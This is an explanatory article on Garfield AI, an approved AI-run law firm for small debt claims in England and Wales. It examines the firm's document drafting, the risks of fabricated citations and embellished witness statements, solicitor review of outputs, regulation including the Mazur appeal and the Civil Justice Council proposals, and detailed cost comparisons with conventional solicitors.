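Language models are good at writing demand letters. Stanford Justice Innovation, which has worked on AI-drafted letters to landlords for disabled tenants in California, says these letters follow a fairly standard structure. The most likely errors are therefore factual, such as the wrong legal name for the customer, a sum that ignores a part-payment, or no mention of a complaint the customer has already made. If the café had told the designer in April that the menus had a misprint, a letter that didn't mention it would make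 her look unreasonable later.

Most claims on the platform end at about this stage. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young describes a user who expected a hard fight over about £7,000. The user spent four minutes in total on the platform, and the debtor paid within weeks of receiving the letter. Young calls the case the firm's "crown jewel" for efficiency, so it is a best case. It is also very weak evidence of the quality of the drafting, because a debtor who receives a law firm's letter may pay after reading only the letterhead and the sum.

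### The claim form and particulars

If the company ignores the letter, the software drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim. The particulars have to describe the contract, the work, the invoice and the failure to pay. They must also state the interest rate, the date interest starts, the total interest so far and the daily amount. All the interest figures follow by rule from the facts in the table.

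An incomplete description of the contract is harder to detect, because checks on dates and money would not reveal it. Particulars based only on the designer's written contract would cover the menus and signs but leave out the £1,400 of website pages, which she and the company agreed over the phone. Finding the omission would depend on the designer being asked about spoken agreements at intake, as Taquidir was, and remembering to mention the call.

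Once the claimant approves the papers, the software sends them to the court electronically. Young told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield submits claim forms and receives data through the county court's application programming interface (API), which lets computer systems exchange data. According to the Xero listing, Garfield obtains county court judgments through Money Claim Online, one of the court service's websites. The connection should save retyping and postal delays, but it won't prevent a wrong sum from being submitted.

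The next steps depend on the company's response, and rules determine most of the decisions. If the company receives the particulars on 7 September, it has until 21 September to respond, or until 5 October to file a defence if it acknowledges the claim in time. If it does nothing, the software prepares a request for default judgment. If it admits the debt but asks for time to pay, the software guides the designer through the choice to accept or refuse.

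### When the customer files a defence

When a defence arrives, the software has to deal with an argument that the opponent wrote. Suppose the café company says it owes nothing for the website pages because nobody agreed to them in writing, and counterclaims £600 for reprinting the misprinted menus. The model has to identify each allegation and match it to the designer's evidence. The designer then has to say which allegations she accepts and which she disputes. Treating the whole document as a defence and overlooking the counterclaim would be a serious failure, because the company may be able to get judgment on the counterclaim by default if she doesn't answer it in time.

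The counterclaim in Taquidir's case was for £1,500, according to The Lawyer Portal. If it had succeeded, it would have substantially reduced her award.

Rules determine most of the directions questionnaire, including its layout and deadline, but only the claimant can supply her witnesses' holiday dates. If she forgets one, the court may schedule the hearing for a day when a witness is abroad. The software also helps claimants prepare for the compulsory telephone mediation.

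Witness statements carry the greatest risk because they turn a person's memory into a signed account that a judge will treat as evidence. A language model writes fluently whether or not it has enough information, so it can turn "I think it was in March" into "On 3 March", or add a plausible reason for something the witness never explained. A busy witness may sign the statement without noticing the change. The opposing barrister can then ask about a detail that the witness doesn't remember, which makes the whole statement less believable. Li praised the detail in Taquidir's four statements, but detail only helps if it came from the witnesses.

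Judges and lawyers share this worry. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, has proposed requiring litigators to declare that they did not use AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) interprets this as barring AI from generating, editing or rephrasing any part of a statement. In a later update, the council's working group described concerns that AI may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The group saw no need for extra rules on pleadings (the formal documents setting out each side's case) or written arguments.

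If this proposal became a rule and covered small claims, Garfield might have to stop drafting the documents that impressed Li most. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) has terms of reference that concern AI use by legal representatives, so a similar rule could bind Garfield, which is a law firm, but leave a claimant without a lawyer free to write her statement with ChatGPT. That would be odd, especially since Sir Colin Birss, who chairs the working group, has described platforms like Garfield as "absolutely at the core" of improving access to justice, according to the Law Society of Scotland.

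The last job before the hearing is to prepare the trial bundle. The software puts the documents in order, numbers the pages and builds an index, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. It also writes a skeleton argument, a short outline of the case for the judge, and a note for people who have never been to court, with advice such as wearing a suit and arriving on time. If the designer's hearing took place on 15 June 2027, 41 weeks after she issued the claim, she would have to send her documents by 1 June, and the interest on her claim would have reached about £645 by the hearing. Fixed rules are enough to calculate the deadline and the interest, but not to find the one page that matters among 150 pages of WhatsApp messages.

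### Why the software proposes no case law

Garfield's software cannot suggest earlier judgments to support a claim. The SRA called case law "a high-risk area" for language models when it approved the firm, and the Law Gazette reported that the exclusion was one of the regulator's conditions. A language model produces text that resembles what it has learned from, and legal citations follow a regular form of two names, a year, a court and a number, so a model can easily generate a convincing citation whether or not the case exists. The Law Gazette reported that, by 9 June 2026, one count had reached 1,598 court cases worldwide involving content made up by AI, including 59 in the UK. Most involved fabricated case law.

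Young told China Newsweek that most small debt disputes are about facts, as Taquidir's was, so the exclusion removes a large risk without making the software much less useful. The expert system still applies some law, such as the time limit for suing. Young argues that programmers could encode much more of English law this way, including rules that judges developed case by case.

But this does not cover the café company's argument about the website pages, which raises the legal question of whether two businesses can change a contract over the phone if the contract says that changes must be in writing. The Supreme Court held in *Rock Advertising v MWB* in 2018 that such a clause is generally effective, so the company has a good argument for not paying the £1,400. The court left room for an exception, which could apply if the company led the designer to rely on the phone agreement despite the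 clause, but a spoken promise is not enough by itself.

Unless a claimant knows about that exception, she may think a message in which the manager told her not to bother with paperwork is trivial and leave it out of the bundle. The law determines which facts matter, so software that handles facts well can still collect the wrong ones if nobody has encoded the relevant rule. The designer could ask a barrister, as Taquidir did before her trial, or hope that the judge knows the case and asks the right question, but by the hearing the deadline for documents has passed.

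Leaving out case law also does not prevent other kinds of error. Howorth, a lawyer quoted by the Law Gazette, thinks a plausible clause that is "simply wrong" is the harder problem. A false citation is easy to check against a database, but there is no database for checking details such as what the café manager said on the phone.

### Evidence on the quality of the documents

There is little independent evidence on Garfield's drafting. The best comes from Li, who worked from a full set of papers and found one error, but he saw only one case and his client had paid for the papers. According to China Newsweek, about 1% of the roughly 700 claims on the platform were defended, or around seven claims. So Garfield has produced letters for hundreds of debts, but replies to a defence, witness statements and bundles for only a handful.

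The public ratings are weak evidence of how well Garfield works. In July 2026 it had five stars out of five on Xero's app store, but from only three reviews, one of them posted under the name Philip Young.

Some lawyers think the software does less than its publicity suggests. The London law firm Teacher Stern says in *Garfield.law & the 'Robot Solicitor' Sensation* that it "simply fills out forms based on user input". That reasonably describes the work on most claims, which end after a letter or a default judgment, but not the work on a contested case like Taquidir's.

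A controlled study would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could give the same set of debts to people using Garfield, people using a general chatbot and people working alone, then ask district judges to grade the papers without knowing how each was prepared. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for small claims, or to have used a similar method to test how well language models draft court documents for people without lawyers.

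*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the closest research, counts filings in US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Between the 2019 and 2025 financial years, the number of cases with at least one self-represented party rose by 62%, while the number with lawyers on every side fell by 3%. Self-representation grew most in the kinds of lawsuit that need the most drafting. One would expect this if AI had made drafting easier, but the study is observational. ChatGPT also did not appear until late 2022, so AI can't explain any growth before then.

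A rise in filings also doesn't show that the documents were good. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal complaints by people without lawyers, warns that more filing may give people "access to drafting rather than access to remedies". The rise could also come from a few persistent litigants suing more often.

The same research on federal cases found no rise in California's small claims filings. Those courts do not allow lawyers to appear, and a claimant starts a case with a one-page form, so a drafting tool has little to add. The English small claims track requires more writing, especially once a defendant disputes the claim. If drafting holds creditors back, software like Garfield should help most in defended claims, where it has the shortest track record.

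## Who checks the work and who answers for it

Few outsiders have seen Garfield's documents, so a client depends on whoever checks them before they go out. She also needs someone to hold responsible if they are wrong.

### What the SRA approved

The SRA published its terms when it announced the approval in May 2025. Garfield's software needs the client's approval before taking any step, and it may not propose case law. The firm must check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential, guard against conflicts of interest and carry the minimum insurance required of every regulated law firm. The SRA said that supervision and monitoring were in place, with closer oversight during the launch, and that named solicitors would be responsible for "all the system outputs" and for anything that went wrong.

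Most of these are the ordinary duties of a law firm. Crispin Passmore, who used to run regulatory reform at the SRA, said in Legal IT Insider's *Comment* that current legislation does not allow the regulator to authorise an AI to give legal advice. The SRA therefore had to find people to hold accountable. Young is the firm's compliance officer. Every law firm has one, who must make sure it follows the rules and report serious breaches.

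According to China Newsweek, the SRA also looked into Garfield's investors to make sure they would not push the firm to take on cases too quickly. Young told the American Arbitration Association that he checks in with the regulator every quarter. He also said the SRA had told him that work at the level of a reasonably competent human would be more than good enough. That seems a fair standard, but neither Garfield nor the SRA appears to have published an error rate that would let others check whether Garfield meets it.

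Accounts differ on how long the approval took. Young said eight months in several 2025 interviews, including one for Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. In August 2026 China Newsweek reported 18 months, compared with the few weeks an ordinary firm might wait. Young said in Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* that the SRA had authorised the firm in March 2025, two months before announcing it. He had agreed a quiet six-month launch with the regulator, but journalists found out.

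Eight months is the better figure for the formal process, because Young gave it repeatedly and soon afterwards. Eighteen months before March 2025 was September 2023, when he and Long were at an early stage of building the software. The 18-month figure may include informal talks with the regulator from around then, or it may be a mistake.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose the software overlooks the café company's £600 counterclaim in the designer's case, and the company gets a default judgment against her. If she had prepared her papers with a general chatbot, she would be a litigant in person and responsible for the mistake. In their terms of use, chatbot companies usually disclaim responsibility for legal answers. Under official guidance, judges should remind people who rely on chatbots that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

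As a client of Garfield, she could complain to the firm and then to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service for individuals and very small businesses that can order a law firm to pay up to £50,000 in compensation. The firm's insurance would cover a valid claim, and the SRA could discipline Young. She could also sue Garfield for negligence, but a £600 claim would go on the small claims track, where she could not recover her lawyer's fees, so the Ombudsman is the more practical route.

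These protections have limits. A client who loses at trial has no claim against her law firm unless it did the work badly. The approval step protects Garfield as well as the client. If the software showed her a balance of £4,800 and she confirmed it, forgetting the £600 deposit, the firm could argue that checking the facts was her job. That argument would be weaker if the deposit appeared on an invoice she had uploaded.

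When the Law Gazette tried Garfield's chatbot, the chatbot said that it could not give legal advice and that anyone who wanted some "should instruct a solicitor". This is confusing because Garfield is a law firm, so a client might reasonably think she had already done that. The disclaimer probably would not excuse the firm from responsibility for a badly drafted claim, but it could lead to a dispute about whether she was entitled to rely on what the chatbot told her.

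Regulation matters even for the simplest letters. Legal IT Insider points out that most of Garfield's services, such as chasing letters, are not regulated legal services. An unregulated company could therefore sell the designer the same £2 letter, but she would not have the protection of the Ombudsman or compulsory insurance.

Lawyers also face penalties that a software company does not. The Civil Justice Council's February 2026 interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, lists the sanctions that the High Court set out in the 2025 case *Ayinde* for lawyers who put false material before a court. They range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to the regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

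Courts and tribunals have since repeated the warning. According to Slaughter and May, Pinsent Masons reported itself to the SRA after misleading the High Court with AI search results in *Cork v Smith* (2026). In *Munir*, which concerned false citations in two cases, an immigration tribunal said that lawyers who fail to supervise AI properly are likely to face referral too. The risk of referral gives Young a strong personal reason to read what his software writes.

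### Whether a lawyer reads the documents

Legal Cheek and Lawyers Weekly, an Australian legal news site, both reported that no lawyer had overseen the work before trial. That contradicts Young's statement to China Newsweek that he reviews every document. According to the magazine, he is the firm's only lawyer and may need only a few seconds to review a simple document.

Young's account is more likely to be right. He had already told the Law Gazette in May 2025 that he was checking all the output, and that August he was introduced to the American Arbitration Association's listeners as the solicitor who does so. The Civil Justice Council wrote in February 2026 that a human lawyer oversees all of Garfield's documents. Sending papers to court unsupervised would also breach the terms on which the SRA approved the firm. The "no lawyer" version probably grew out of Garfield's announcement, which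 said that Taquidir had used the software for all the legal work before trial. A journalist could easily have left out that a solicitor checked the documents the software wrote.

Young told Legal Futures at the launch, however, that he would move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. In October 2025 the podcast host Bourliout interviewed him and listed one part of the conversation as "when Philip reviews documents and when he doesn't". That suggests he was letting some documents through unread by then, or at least planning to. His statement to China Newsweek is more recent, so he was probably reviewing everything in summer 2026. That still rests on his word, because nobody outside the firm has published a record of what he read or for how long.

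Reports also conflict on whether Young has help. Legal Futures put the team at about 15 people in May 2025, including four solicitors and a barrister, while the Law Gazette described a firm with five employees. The larger number may include advisers and part-time staff. If Young is the only lawyer, his illness or holidays will delay every document unless someone else can step in.

A review of a few seconds can catch only some kinds of mistake. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 300-word letter takes 75 seconds to read. Someone who spends five seconds on it can see whether it is the right type of letter, names the right parties and gives a plausible sum, but cannot compare the sum with the invoice or recalculate the interest. The interest error in Taquidir's case fits this pattern. Her barrister found it, and Young missed it if he reviewed her papers as he says.

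### What a review costs

The public accounts of the case give one hourly rate, the £200 that Dominic Li normally charges as a junior barrister. A solicitor with Young's 25 years of experience would usually cost a client more. But a firm pays less than £200 an hour for an employee's time. A solicitor on £60,000 a year costs an employer about £50 an hour, including tax and pension contributions and assuming 1,500 working hours a year. The table uses both the £200 and £50 rates.

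| Time spent on one document | Cost at £200 an hour | Cost at £50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | £3.33 | £0.83 |
| 5 minutes | £16.67 | £4.17 |
| 20 minutes | £66.67 | £16.67 |

Garfield charges £2 for a reminder and £7.50 plus VAT for a letter before claim. Owens gives the price for filing a claim as £50. At £200 an hour, these prices would cover 36 seconds of a lawyer's time for the reminder, two minutes and 15 seconds for the letter, and 15 minutes for the claim, with nothing left for computing, insurance or the programmers. Reading the 300-word letter once, without checking anything, would cost £4.17 of the £7.50.

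At £50 an hour, the firm could afford to review most letters properly. Five minutes on a letter before claim would leave £3.33 of the fee for everything else, and the £2 fee for a reminder would not cover three minutes even at that lower rate. The prices therefore rule out the kind of review that a client of a conventional firm would expect to pay for, though they do not prove that the review is superficial.

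Young can currently read every document because the volume is low. The platform handled roughly 700 claims between its first users in March 2025 and August 2026, or about 41 a month. If each claim produced three documents and he spent five minutes on each document, he would need about ten hours a month. Ten times as many claims would take about 100 hours, most of a full-time job, and fifty times as many would require four solicitors doing nothing else. He told China Newsweek that visits to the website had risen by 1,000% since the win, though claims may not have risen as much. The Law Gazette noted in 2025 that checking everything personally would not be viable if the system became popular.

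Sampling would make the cost of checking manageable. If a solicitor spent five minutes on one letter in ten, the average cost at £200 an hour would fall from £16.67 to £1.67 a letter. Sampling would protect the firm against its own bad rules much better than it would protect a client with an unusual invoice, because it is more likely to catch faults that affect many claims. Suppose a solicitor reads a random 50 of 1,000 letters. If a badly written rule has put the wrong interest rate in a tenth of the letters, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty letter is over 99%. If a misread date has spoiled only two letters, the chance is about 10%.

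The firm could keep reading the documents in contested cases without much extra work. If each of the seven or so defended claims produced eight documents and a solicitor took 20 minutes to read each document, the reading would take less than 20 hours over 17 months. These documents are also the hardest to write, so checking them is a good use of a lawyer's time.

Undefended claims are worrying because errors in them can easily go unnoticed. A default judgment is usually for the sum in the claim form, and no judge examines the evidence first. An opponent's solicitor would notice if a claim failed to deduct a £600 deposit. If the debtor never opens the envelope, the solicitor who approves the particulars may be the last person who could notice. A sensible sampling plan would include checking the sum in every claim form against the invoice, even if most reminders went out unread.

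### The Mazur litigation

For about six months, it was doubtful whether the law allowed solicitors to delegate this much. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves the "conduct of litigation" to authorised people, and it is a crime for anyone else to do it for a client. The phrase covers starting a claim and taking the formal steps that follow, but not normally sending a letter before claim.

The doubt arose when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, for unpaid fees. It used another firm to bring the claim, and Mazur and Stuart objected because the person handling the case there was not a qualified solicitor. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that a firm's authorisation does not extend to everyone who works there. An unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct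 it personally, even under a solicitor's supervision.

The ruling alarmed firms that recover debts in bulk, because they rely on paralegals and other unauthorised staff to handle the cases. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, whose members do much of this work, took the case to the Court of Appeal.

In 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision ([2026] EWCA Civ 369). It held that an unauthorised person may, on behalf of an authorised person, carry out the tasks involved in conducting litigation. The authorised person must keep responsibility for the work and properly direct, manage, supervise and control it. The supervision required depends on the circumstances, and the court left the details largely to the regulators.

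The difference matters to Garfield if Young stops reading everything. Under the High Court's approach, it would have been hard to argue that a solicitor had conducted a claim if no solicitor had seen the claim form. The Court of Appeal's test is easier to satisfy, because a solicitor who designs the process, decides which cases need attention and checks a proper sample could argue that he controls the work without approving each document.

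But the case was about a human employee, and applying it to software requires an extra step because software is not a legal person and cannot hold or lack authorisation. One view is that the software is only a tool, like a word processor, so Young conducts every claim himself. That view works well when he reads a document before it goes to court, but less well when he doesn't, because a word processor does not decide what to write. The other view is that the software is like a paralegal, so the question is whether Young supervises it well enough.

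The second view seems closer to how the firm works, but the comparison with a paralegal is imperfect. A paralegal who misunderstands the interest rules will get only their own files wrong, and a colleague may notice, whereas a mistake in Garfield's rules affects every claim that relies on them. But a programmer can fix a faulty rule permanently, while a paralegal may make a different mistake every day. A regulator could reasonably ask for more testing of the software and less reading of individual letters than it would expect for a junior employee. The Court of Appeal's test allows this, but it doesn't set a minimum number of documents to check or minutes to spend checking them.

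*Mazur* was about delegation inside a law firm, so the judgment also does little to define what unregulated products may do. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft particulars of claim and then files them herself is conducting her own litigation, which the law allows. Young says a company must be regulated to do what Garfield does, which includes sending the claim to the court. The judgment gives little guidance on products between these two, which fill in the form, calculate the deadlines and show the user which button to press.

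### The proposed declaration on witness statements

The Civil Justice Council's interim report would add no new requirements for most AI drafting, including particulars of claim, defences and written arguments, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes responsibility for it. If that proposal is adopted, Young could continue to put his name to the software's particulars without saying which sentences it wrote.

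The proposed declaration would apply only to witness statements prepared for trial, not to those for earlier stages of a case. The lawyer would have to confirm that AI had not generated or rephrased any of the evidence, but could still use AI to transcribe an interview or correct spelling and grammar. The council may consider litigants in person separately.

The council's reason is that nobody can easily tell afterwards what the witness said and what the software added. Unless the lawyer keeps notes or a recording of the interview, a polished statement may mislead the court. This is a good argument against pasting a few notes into a chatbot, but it is less convincing against a system that stores what the witness typed, since someone could compare the answers with the finished statement. Long told the American Arbitration Association that Garfield tracks everything its users do. That record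 would help only if each witness answered the questions personally. If the claimant answered for her witnesses, it would show only what she thought they would say.

The Civil Justice Council took responses until 14 April 2026. A later update from its working group kept the distinction between argument and evidence. In mid-November 2026 the council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed the interim report but no final one. Even a final report would only be advice to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee.

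As drafted, the declaration probably would not apply to small claims. The council wants to put it in a practice direction for the Business and Property Courts, which deal with commercial cases, and in Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which governs evidence in civil cases generally. But rule 27.2 excludes Part 32 from the small claims track, apart from the judge's general power to control the evidence. The interim report does not discuss small claims, so it is unclear whether the council meant to leave them out. The rule committee could extend the declaration to small claims by changing Part 27, and a judge could presumably ask for something similar in a particular case.

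The same exemption already helps Garfield. Outside the small claims track, a practice direction under Part 32 says that witness statements should be in the witness's own words if practicable. The *White Book*, the standard guide to the rules, says this "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI in drafting them". Garfield's four statements for Taquidir might have caused problems on a higher track even without a new rule. Young told Legal Futures that Garfield could one day have a role in fast-track claims, which are usually worth more than £10,000. The firm would need to change how its software works to draft witness statements for those claims.

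If the declaration did apply to small claims, Garfield could still prepare the rest of the file but would need another way to produce the witness statements. A solicitor who spent two hours on each of Taquidir's four statements, at £200 an hour, would have added £1,600 to a bill of about £400. The proposal would allow Garfield to record each witness answering questions and produce a transcript instead, but a transcript of someone remembering a conversation in a bar would be long and hard to follow.

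The cheapest option would be for witnesses to write their own statements, with the software checking only the spelling and grammar. That would suit a confident writer, but Taquidir, whose first language is not English, might have needed more help. Correcting a sentence is also hard to separate from rephrasing it. A program that changes "he say he pay me monthly" to "he said he would pay me monthly" fixes the grammar but also turns an ambiguous remark into a promise.

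## What the case cost, and what solicitors and barristers charge

Garfield charges per document. A reminder costs £2, or £2.40 with VAT (the 20% sales tax), and a letter before claim costs £7.50, or £9 with VAT. Filing a claim starts at £50, according to O'Sullivan. China Newsweek reports that no single document costs more than £100.

None of these accounts gives a price for the later documents, but Tamires Camal Taquidir's bill is a rough guide. She paid about £400 for at least nine documents, four of them witness statements. If the letter and the claim cost £57.50 together, the other seven averaged a little under £50 each, which is very cheap for a witness statement.

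Court fees and any barrister's fees are extra. On Litigating AI, Philip Young said Garfield takes no percentage of the debt and charges no subscription, because he thinks either would put small creditors off. He also said he had set each fee, where possible, at or below the amount the court lets a winner recover for that step.

### What Taquidir spent

Taquidir paid Garfield £400 and the court £801. Her barrister, Dominic Li, charged less than £1,000 for two days' preparation and the three-hour hearing, according to China Newsweek. The totals in the table include £1,000 for his fee, so they are upper limits, and they assume that she paid him herself.

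| Item | Paid before judgment | Recoverable after winning | Left for her to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | about £400 | about £100 | about £300 |
| Barrister | up to £1,000 | nothing | up to £1,000 |
| Court fees | £801 | £801 | nothing |
| Total | up to £2,201 | about £901 | up to £1,300 |

Wards' *Pricing*, a law firm's price list, lists a fixed contribution to legal fees for issuing a claim of £100 for debts between £5,000 and £10,000 and £50 for the smallest debts. Taquidir has to pay the rest of Garfield's fee and all of Li's.

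Winning cost her up to £1,300, or about 19% of the debt. The £400 that most of the coverage mentions is less than 6%. She had to pay up to £2,201 before the judgment. If the judge had believed the defendant, she would have lost all of it and might also have had to pay the £1,500 counterclaim.

O'Sullivan wrote that she won £7,000 "after spending just £400 on legal fees", which leaves out Li. Computer Weekly more carefully called the £400 "Garfield AI fees". The Lawyer Portal described it as £400 "plus disbursements", which are payments a law firm makes to others for its client, such as court fees and barristers' fees. That is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss that disbursements made up most of the bill.

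Her position could be worse than this for two reasons. First, the reports don't make clear whether the £400 and Li's fee include VAT. If VAT was extra, she paid up to £2,481 and could not recover as much as £1,580 of it, unless her business was registered for VAT and could reclaim the tax. Second, the £7,000 award may already include the court fees and the fixed £100, in which case she would keep about £4,800 of it before VAT, instead of £5,700.

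She could commit the money in stages. Sending the letter cost her less than £10. Issuing the claim brought her spending to a little over £500, nearly all of it the court's fee. Most of the bill came after the business filed its defence, when a trial with a barrister would cost her up to £1,700 more. A claimant can therefore find out cheaply whether a debtor will pay on demand, but finding out whether a judge will believe her costs much more.

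Garfield's listing describes its fees as recoverable from the debtor "if you win". That is roughly right for a claim that ends in default judgment, where the fixed contribution should cover most or all of the fee for issuing it. It is misleading for a case like that of Taquidir, who could recover only about a quarter of what she paid the firm. Young said on the podcast that a winner should get back "the majority" of the fee, but that is also wrong once the client has to pay for several witness statements.

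### Who paid the barrister

Taquidir most likely paid Li, but no published account says so definitively. China Newsweek writes that she engaged him, while Legal Futures and One Essex Court write that Garfield instructed him. Both can be true, because a law firm normally instructs the barrister on the client's behalf and then adds the fee to the client's bill. The Lawyer Portal's phrase "plus disbursements" also fits that arrangement.

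Some Legal Cheek readers suspected otherwise. One thought Garfield might have paid Li without charging Taquidir, and pointed out that a firm could not do this for long. If Garfield did pay, Taquidir spent about £1,201 before judgment, or about £300 once she had recovered her court fees. Young's remark that she could not afford lawyers doesn't show whether she paid Li, because he was talking about the cost of the whole case.

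The defendant had to pay his own solicitor and barrister. After losing, he also owed the £7,000 and probably the court fees, so fighting the claim may well have cost him more than paying it would have.

### How solicitors price the same work

Law firms in England and Wales must publish their prices for recovering business debts of up to £100,000, but they present them differently. Wards charges separately for the letter, the particulars and the request for default judgment. Herrington Carmichael's *Debt Recovery Up To £100,000 Pricing Guide* (2026) gives a fixed fee for the letter and an estimate for the claim. Willans' *Legal fees for our debt recovery services* gives the actual charges for a recent debt of about £2,200. Tees Law's *Pricing*, Max Engel's *Court Claims* and a June price list titled *Debt recovery* (2026) list a package that runs from the letter to default judgment.

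These prices apply only while the debtor does not dispute the debt. For defended claims, Nockolds' *Costing Guide* (2026) has an overall estimate, and Fosters Solicitors' *Debt collection costs information* (2026) has the hours that the firm expects each task to take. Applying the Fosters hours to Taquidir's case gives this:

- issuing the claim, 1 to 2 hours;
- reviewing the defence and drafting a reply, 1 to 2 hours;
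- dealing with the counterclaim, 2 to 3 hours;
- directions, 1 to 2 hours;
- four witness statements, 8 to 12 hours;
- preparing for the hearing, 2 to 4 hours.

The total is 15 to 25 hours. At £185 an hour, the firm's lowest rate, the work would cost £2,775 to £4,625 before VAT. That rate is reasonable because Fosters expects trainees and paralegals to do much of the work on small claims, though a supervising partner would charge £295 an hour. These figures exclude the letter before claim and the solicitor's time on the day of the hearing.

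Another check is the official guideline hourly rates, which judges use in larger cases to decide how much of the winner's legal bill the loser should pay. They do not limit what a solicitor can charge a client, and they are lower outside central London. Saunders Law's *Price Information* says the London firm charges very similar rates: £148 an hour for a trainee or paralegal, £260 for a junior solicitor and £398 for a solicitor with over eight years' experience. At those rates, 15 to 25 hours would cost £2,220 to £3,700 if a trainee did all the work, and £5,970 to £9,950 if a senior solicitor did.

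The table gives prices for an undisputed or defended debt of about £7,000, except for the Willans example. It excludes court fees.

| Work | Who charges | Without VAT | With VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter before claim | Garfield | £7.50 | £9 |
| Letter before claim | Wards | £50 | £60 |
| Letter before claim | *Debt recovery* | £75 | £90 |
| Letter before claim | Willans (£2,200 debt) | £100 | £120 |
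| Letter before claim | Herrington Carmichael | £200 | £240 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | Garfield | £57.50 to £207.50 | £69 to £249 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | Wards | £200 | £240 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | Willans (£2,200 debt) | £285 | £342 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | *Debt recovery* | £325 | £390 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | Herrington Carmichael | £785 to £1,200 | £942 to £1,440 |
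| Letter, claim and default judgment | Tees Law | £1,250 | £1,500 |
| Letter, claim and default judgment | Max Engel | £2,000 | £2,400 |
| Preparing a defended claim | Garfield (Taquidir's case) | about £400 | about £480 |
| Preparing a defended claim | Wards (straightforward case) | £1,500 to £2,550 | £1,800 to £3,060 |
| Preparing a defended claim | Fosters Solicitors (hours for Taquidir's case) | £2,775 to £4,625 | £3,330 to £5,550 |
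| Preparing a defended claim | Nockolds | from £5,000 | from £6,000 |
| Barrister for the hearing | Dominic Li | under £1,000 | under £1,200 |
| Barrister for the hearing | Fosters Solicitors (junior or trainee barrister) | £500 to £750 | £600 to £900 |
| One hour of a solicitor's or paralegal's time | Saunders Law (close to guideline rates) | £148 to £398 | £178 to £478 |

Garfield's range for an undisputed claim is wide because the price of its default judgment request is unclear. The lower figure covers only the letter and a £50 charge for the claim. The upper figure assumes the claim and the request cost £100 each. The table treats Garfield's £400, Li's fee and the Nockolds estimate as prices before VAT.

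### Where the gap opens

Until the debtor files a defence, the cheapest solicitors charge little more than Garfield. Wards charges £51 more for the letter, including VAT. Its whole package to default judgment costs £240, which could be slightly less than Garfield's total if Garfield's court documents cost close to £100 each. The winner can recover £100 for issuing the claim and, according to Herrington Carmichael, £22 or £30 for the judgment, depending on its size. At the £30 rate, a Wards client who won by default and collected the money would be £110 out of pocket.

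A creditor who hires the first firm she finds could pay far more. Max Engel charges ten times as much as Wards for very similar tasks. Prices can vary widely even under a shared brand. QualitySolicitors' *Debt recovery* puts an undisputed claim of this size at £600 with VAT, while QualitySolicitors' *Debt Recovery fees* puts it at £1,000 to £2,500. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *Debt Recovery* (2024), the stages from the letter to default judgment total £1,400 to £2,700.

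The highest prices, however, are a poor comparison with a £7.50 letter because they are for different services. Summit Law's *Price Transparency* lists a price of at least £4,500 plus VAT for the letter and the claim alone, but it quotes a court fee of 5% of the debt, which applies only to claims above £10,000. Saunders Law charges £1,500 to £4,000 before VAT for its initial work, which includes a meeting, advice and a review of the documents as well as the letter.

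The gap becomes large once the defendant files a defence. Wards' estimate rises from £200 to between £1,500 and £2,550 before VAT, and the firm warns that going to trial may cost more. Herrington Carmichael would charge £350 to £525 plus VAT for two or three hours spent reading the defence and advising on it, about as much as Taquidir paid Garfield for her whole case. Fraser Dawbarns' *Debt Recovery (Up to £100,000)* lists a fee of £250 plus VAT for completing the questionnaire that helps the judge choose a track.

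Solicitors can offer a fixed price for an undisputed debt because they know what work it will involve. Once the debtor replies, the work depends on what he alleges and how many people have to give evidence, so Nockolds stops charging fixed fees at that point and charges £220 to £350 an hour plus VAT. In Taquidir's case, the four witness statements account for about half of the hours in the Fosters calculation. Garfield charges a fixed price for each of these documents, and its preparation cost her roughly £2,400 to £4,200 less than a solicitor's would have on the Fosters figures.

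Some firms fix prices for simpler defended cases. In Howell Jones' *Defended Small Claims (up to £10,000)* (2021), the three stages for a debt between £5,000 and £7,500 cost £900 plus VAT, not including the fee for an advocate at the hearing. That list is five years old and excludes counterclaims. Norrie Waite's *small claims* prices a document review, a letter, the particulars and the directions questionnaire at £950 plus VAT in total, excluding any witness statement.

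In a simpler case, with one witness and no counterclaim, the Fosters hours fall to between 7 and 13, which cost £1,295 to £2,405 before VAT. China Newsweek's estimate that solicitors would charge £1,500 to £3,000 for a claim like Taquidir's fits a simpler case better than hers.

Garfield advertises its service as "10× cheaper than a traditional law firm". Based on the Fosters figures, preparing Taquidir's case would have cost about 7 to 12 times what Garfield charged, so the slogan is fair for a contested claim. It is wrong for an undisputed claim, which costs at most three and a half times as much at Wards as at Garfield.

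The slogan also applies only to the preparation. With a solicitor and the same barrister and court fees, her whole case would have cost about £4,600 to £6,400 before VAT. It cost £2,201, between a third and a half of that. Cheaper documents alone cannot cut the total bill tenfold for a claimant who also wants a barrister.

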